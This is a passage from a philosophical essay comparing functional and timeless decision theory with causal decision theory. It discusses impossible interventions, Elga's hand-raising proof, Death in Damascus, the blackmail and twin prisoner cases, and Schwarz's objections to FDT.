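This is a reason to connect the two displays, but it doesn't answer Drescher, because Dai's agent also expects the calculators to agree. Its mathematical intuition gives a high probability to the histories in which they do. Yudkowsky's better reason is that an intervention cuts arrows in the diagram. If the diagram distinguishes what determines the output from what the output determines, the agent can use it to work out which inferences to block. Conditioning doesn't provide this information. But making the cut requires knowing which way the arrows point, and anyone who drops the arrows has to build the same information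 into P_Y.

### Impossible interventions

Yudkowsky and Soares reply to the complaint that FDT agents reason about impossibilities by arguing that causal agents do too. If the world is deterministic, the past and the laws of nature allow an agent only one act, yet a causal theorist imagines the agent doing something else while the past stays the same. An FDT agent likewise imagines a function returning something other than its only output. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that any principled objection to "controlling" a function's output also counts against a deterministic agent's control over its own act, so the objection doesn't favor either theory.

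They argue that the causal theorist's version is the more harmful one, using the case in which Death has already written down where to find the agent. Surviving is worth $1,000,000 to the agent, and fleeing from Damascus to Aleppo costs $1,000. An FDT agent stays and saves the $1,000. A causal agent that expects to stay would rather flee, and one that expects to flee would rather stay. On a procedure that Joyce endorses, the agent adjusts its expectations until neither option looks better. This happens when it gives Damascus a probability of 50.05%:

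- staying seems worth 0.4995 × $1,000,000 + $1,000, or $500,500
- fleeing seems worth 0.5005 × $1,000,000, or $500,500

Someone then offers the agent, for $1, a truly random coin that even Death can't predict. Using it would give the agent a real 50% chance of survival. Together with the chance of saving the cost of the journey, that is worth $500,500. The agent declines because its present options already seem to be worth that much, even though it fully believes it will die without the coin. Ahmed, an evidential theorist, had raised similar concerns. Schwarz answers in *On Functional Decision Theory* that most causal theorists don't accept that their theory goes wrong in such cases.

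The argument from parity is weaker than it looks if the causal theorist lets either the past or the laws differ. A world with a different past, or with one small exception to the actual laws, is possible, whereas a world in which 678 × 987 is 669168 is not. The two theories are in the same position only if the causal theorist keeps both the past and the laws exactly as they are, because the act then contradicts them.

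### Betting on the laws and on the past

Ahmed devised decision problems in which giving up either the past or the laws has bad results. Elga (2021) adapts them into a simple proof in *Confession of a causal decision theorist*. Let D be a deterministic theory of physics that the agent thinks is probably true. Let H be the claim that the state of the world at the first moment of 1900, together with D, implies that she raises her hand now.

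In the first problem, she raises her hand to affirm D and keeps it down to deny D, and she cares only about telling the truth. She should obviously raise it. In the second, H being true is worth $1,000,000 to her, and keeping her hand down is worth $1,000. She can't affect the state of the world in 1900, and she is $1,000 better off keeping her hand down whatever that state was. A causal theorist who takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem should therefore keep it down.

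Elga proves that no theory can give both answers if it values each option by supposing the agent takes it and averaging over the outcomes. CDT and EDT, in their usual forms, both work this way. Let P_up and P_down be the agent's probabilities when she supposes that she raises her hand and that she keeps it down, respectively.

1. If D is true and she raises her hand, H must be true, so P_up(H) ≥ P_up(D).
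2. If D is true and she keeps it down, H must be false, so P_down(H) ≤ P_down(not-D).
3. In the first problem, raising her hand is better only if P_up(D) > P_down(not-D).
4. Therefore P_up(H) > P_down(H). If H is valuable enough, she should raise her hand in the second problem as well.

Suppose that she gives D a 90% probability whichever option she considers. H is then at least 90% likely if she raises her hand and at most 10% likely if she doesn't, so raising her hand is better by at least $799,000. She can't keep the probability of H the same for both options without becoming less confident in D. If H stays at 50%, D can be at most 50% likely on either supposition, so she would lose her confidence in physics merely by considering what to do.

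Causal theorists therefore have a problem much like TDT's, since they must either let some fact that the agent can't cause vary with her choice or change how they value options. This is good support for Yudkowsky and Soares on the narrow point about impossibility, but it doesn't justify drawing arrows between computations, because the proof is about the past and the laws, not what a twin or a predictor would do.

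### Changing the past, the laws or the probabilities

Cian Dorr holds that if someone in a deterministic world had acted differently, the laws would have been the same and the past would have been different, although nobody causes the past. An agent who uses these counterfactuals raises her hand in both of Elga's problems. Ahmed objects that a theory built on dependence without causation shouldn't be called causal. Schwarz, in *Fixing the Past and the Laws (EDC, ch.5)*, would still prefer such a theory to EDT, but he wonders what makes the act good. A desirable past would accompany the act without existing because of it, so we couldn't praise the agent for bringing it about.

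Like TDT, Dorr's view lets non-causal dependence guide a choice. It avoids the problem of impossible suppositions, because a different past is possible and the laws of physics determine which pasts go with which choices. But its defenders also face the worry that this dependence is too strong. If the state of the world in 1900 can vary with a choice, they have to explain why the Predictor's move, which is also in the past, does not.

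Elga describes a compromise by Boris Kment. Before evaluating an option, the agent assumes that the option is compatible with every truth she can't causally influence. Roughly, she considers raising her hand only on the assumption that the laws and the past allow it. She gives up the causal argument for keeping her hand down in the second problem, but can rely on similar arguments in many other cases. Kment's agent never has to imagine a contradiction. But she has to know which truths she can't influence, and a defender of TDT would say there are fewer of these than a causal theorist would.

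Others revise how causal theorists treat the laws of nature. On the standard account, if determinism is true and the agent had acted otherwise, the laws would have been different. *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory* (2021) points out that this makes CDT advise people to deny Newtonian physics, however confident they are that it is true. One of its two remedies adds impossible worlds to the standard account, and the other describes the decision using terms that refer to the same thing in every hypothetical situation. A causal theorist who adopts the first remedy can't reject TDT merely for using impossible worlds, and also has to say which impossible worlds are closest.

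*Causal counterfactuals without miracles or backtracking* (Gallow, 2022) offers an account of counterfactuals on which, if we had chosen differently, nothing would have violated the laws and the universe would have begun in the same way. These two claims seem to conflict. Schwarz explains in *Gallow on causal counterfactuals without miracles and backtracking* why the account doesn't convince him. *Decision-making under determinism* makes the related suggestion that the laws themselves specify what various interventions would lead to. The laws and the past might then entail that an agent lowers her hand and still determine what would result if she raised it. This comes close to setting a logical node whose value is already fixed, but physicists can test what follows from an intervention on a physical system, and nobody can test what would follow from changing the product of two numbers.

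*Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist* (Fusco 2023) defends both of the causal theorist's original answers. Fusco treats the laws as an extremely accurate predictor of the agent's choice. Elga's proof uses the same starting probabilities in both problems. Fusco replies that a causal agent's probabilities change during deliberation, because becoming more confident that she will raise her hand gives her evidence that the laws predicted it. The payoffs in the two problems differ, so the agent can come to expect different choices and decide with different probabilities. This reply doesn't require the past to depend on the present. But it makes the right choice depend on what the agent expects herself to do, which also caused trouble for the player who had to estimate the digit of pi after seeing a full box.

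Schwarz is tempted to say that there is no fact about what the agent should do in such problems, because supposing that she takes a given option isn't well defined there. He shares the intuition that someone with strong evidence for a theory should affirm it. But in Ahmed's version of the problem about the past, the slightly more pleasant act looks right to him, as it does in Newcomb's problem.

### Schwarz's case for ordinary causal theory

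Schwarz also denies that CDT needs impossible scenarios in ordinary problems. When he asks what would happen if a player took one box, he imagines a player whose decision function returns "one box", not one whose function returns "both boxes" while their hand takes one. *On Functional Decision Theory* adds that the well-known versions of CDT by Lewis, Joyce and Skyrms don't require anything stranger. This is a good answer for most versions of Newcomb's problem, but the twin case is harder, because he has to imagine that one player's function returns a different output while the other player's identical function does not.

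His main complaint about FDT is that it recommends acts that are plainly bad for the agent performing them. Yudkowsky and Soares discuss a blackmailer whose program will publish a secret unless the agent pays $1,000. Publication would cost the agent $1,000,000. She runs the program only if she predicts the agent will pay. Suppose she wrongly expects payment from 0.09% of the agents who would refuse.

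| | Average loss before anyone knows who will get a letter | Loss after getting the letter |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Refuse | $900 | $1,000,000 |

An FDT agent refuses to pay even after receiving the blackmail letter. Schwarz considers a version in which the blackmailer wants only $1, and thinks anyone in that position should obviously pay. People who refuse rarely get such letters, but that doesn't help someone who has one. He concedes that neither side can prove its judgement from premises the other accepts.

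Yudkowsky and Soares appeal to the left-hand column when they argue that FDT agents do better. They limit this claim to "fair" problems, where the outcome depends only on what the agent does in that problem. Schwarz points out that a causal theorist won't accept Newcomb's problem as fair, because the outcome also depends on the contents of the box, which the player doesn't control. So the test of fairness relies on the notion of dependence that the two sides disagree about.

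Schwarz also argues that FDT evaluates an act by supposing that FDT recommends it, which is different from supposing that the agent performs it. When the agent with the letter considers refusing, she imagines that FDT recommends refusal. In most of the situations she then imagines, no letter arrives, so she has nothing to refuse. Schwarz wants Yudkowsky and Soares to say openly that this is how they evaluate acts, and to stop claiming that it is what "if I refused" means.

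Schwarz does take the intuitions behind FDT seriously, since people often face threats and chances to cooperate, and evolution might have favoured those who refuse blackmail and help each other. He explains this by what people want. In his version of the twin problem, two prisoners get five years each if both confess and one year each if both stay silent. If only one confesses, that prisoner goes free and the other gets ten years. A selfish causal agent confesses. But if she cares as much about her twin's sentence as her own, she adds the two together:

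| Combined sentence | Twin stays silent | Twin confesses |
|---|---|---|
| Stay silent | 2 years | 10 years |
| Confess | 10 years | 10 years |

Silence is now never worse and sometimes much better, so CDT recommends it. Similarly, someone proud enough to prefer ruin to giving in will refuse to pay a blackmailer. These agents can decide without any relation between computations, so they avoid the problems of impossible outputs, similar algorithms and implementation. Schwarz's causal agent would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but Schwarz thinks such problems almost never arise in a world like ours.

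This explains why evolution might produce people who cooperate, but not why two selfish twins should. Nor does it cover every kind of cooperation. Yudkowsky and Soares describe ten people who can each pay $1,000 to vote, and who each receive $1,000,000 if all ten vote. A group of FDT agents all vote, because each expects the others to reason the same way. Causal agents who expect one another to stay at home don't vote, even if they are unselfish, because a single vote wins nothing for anyone.
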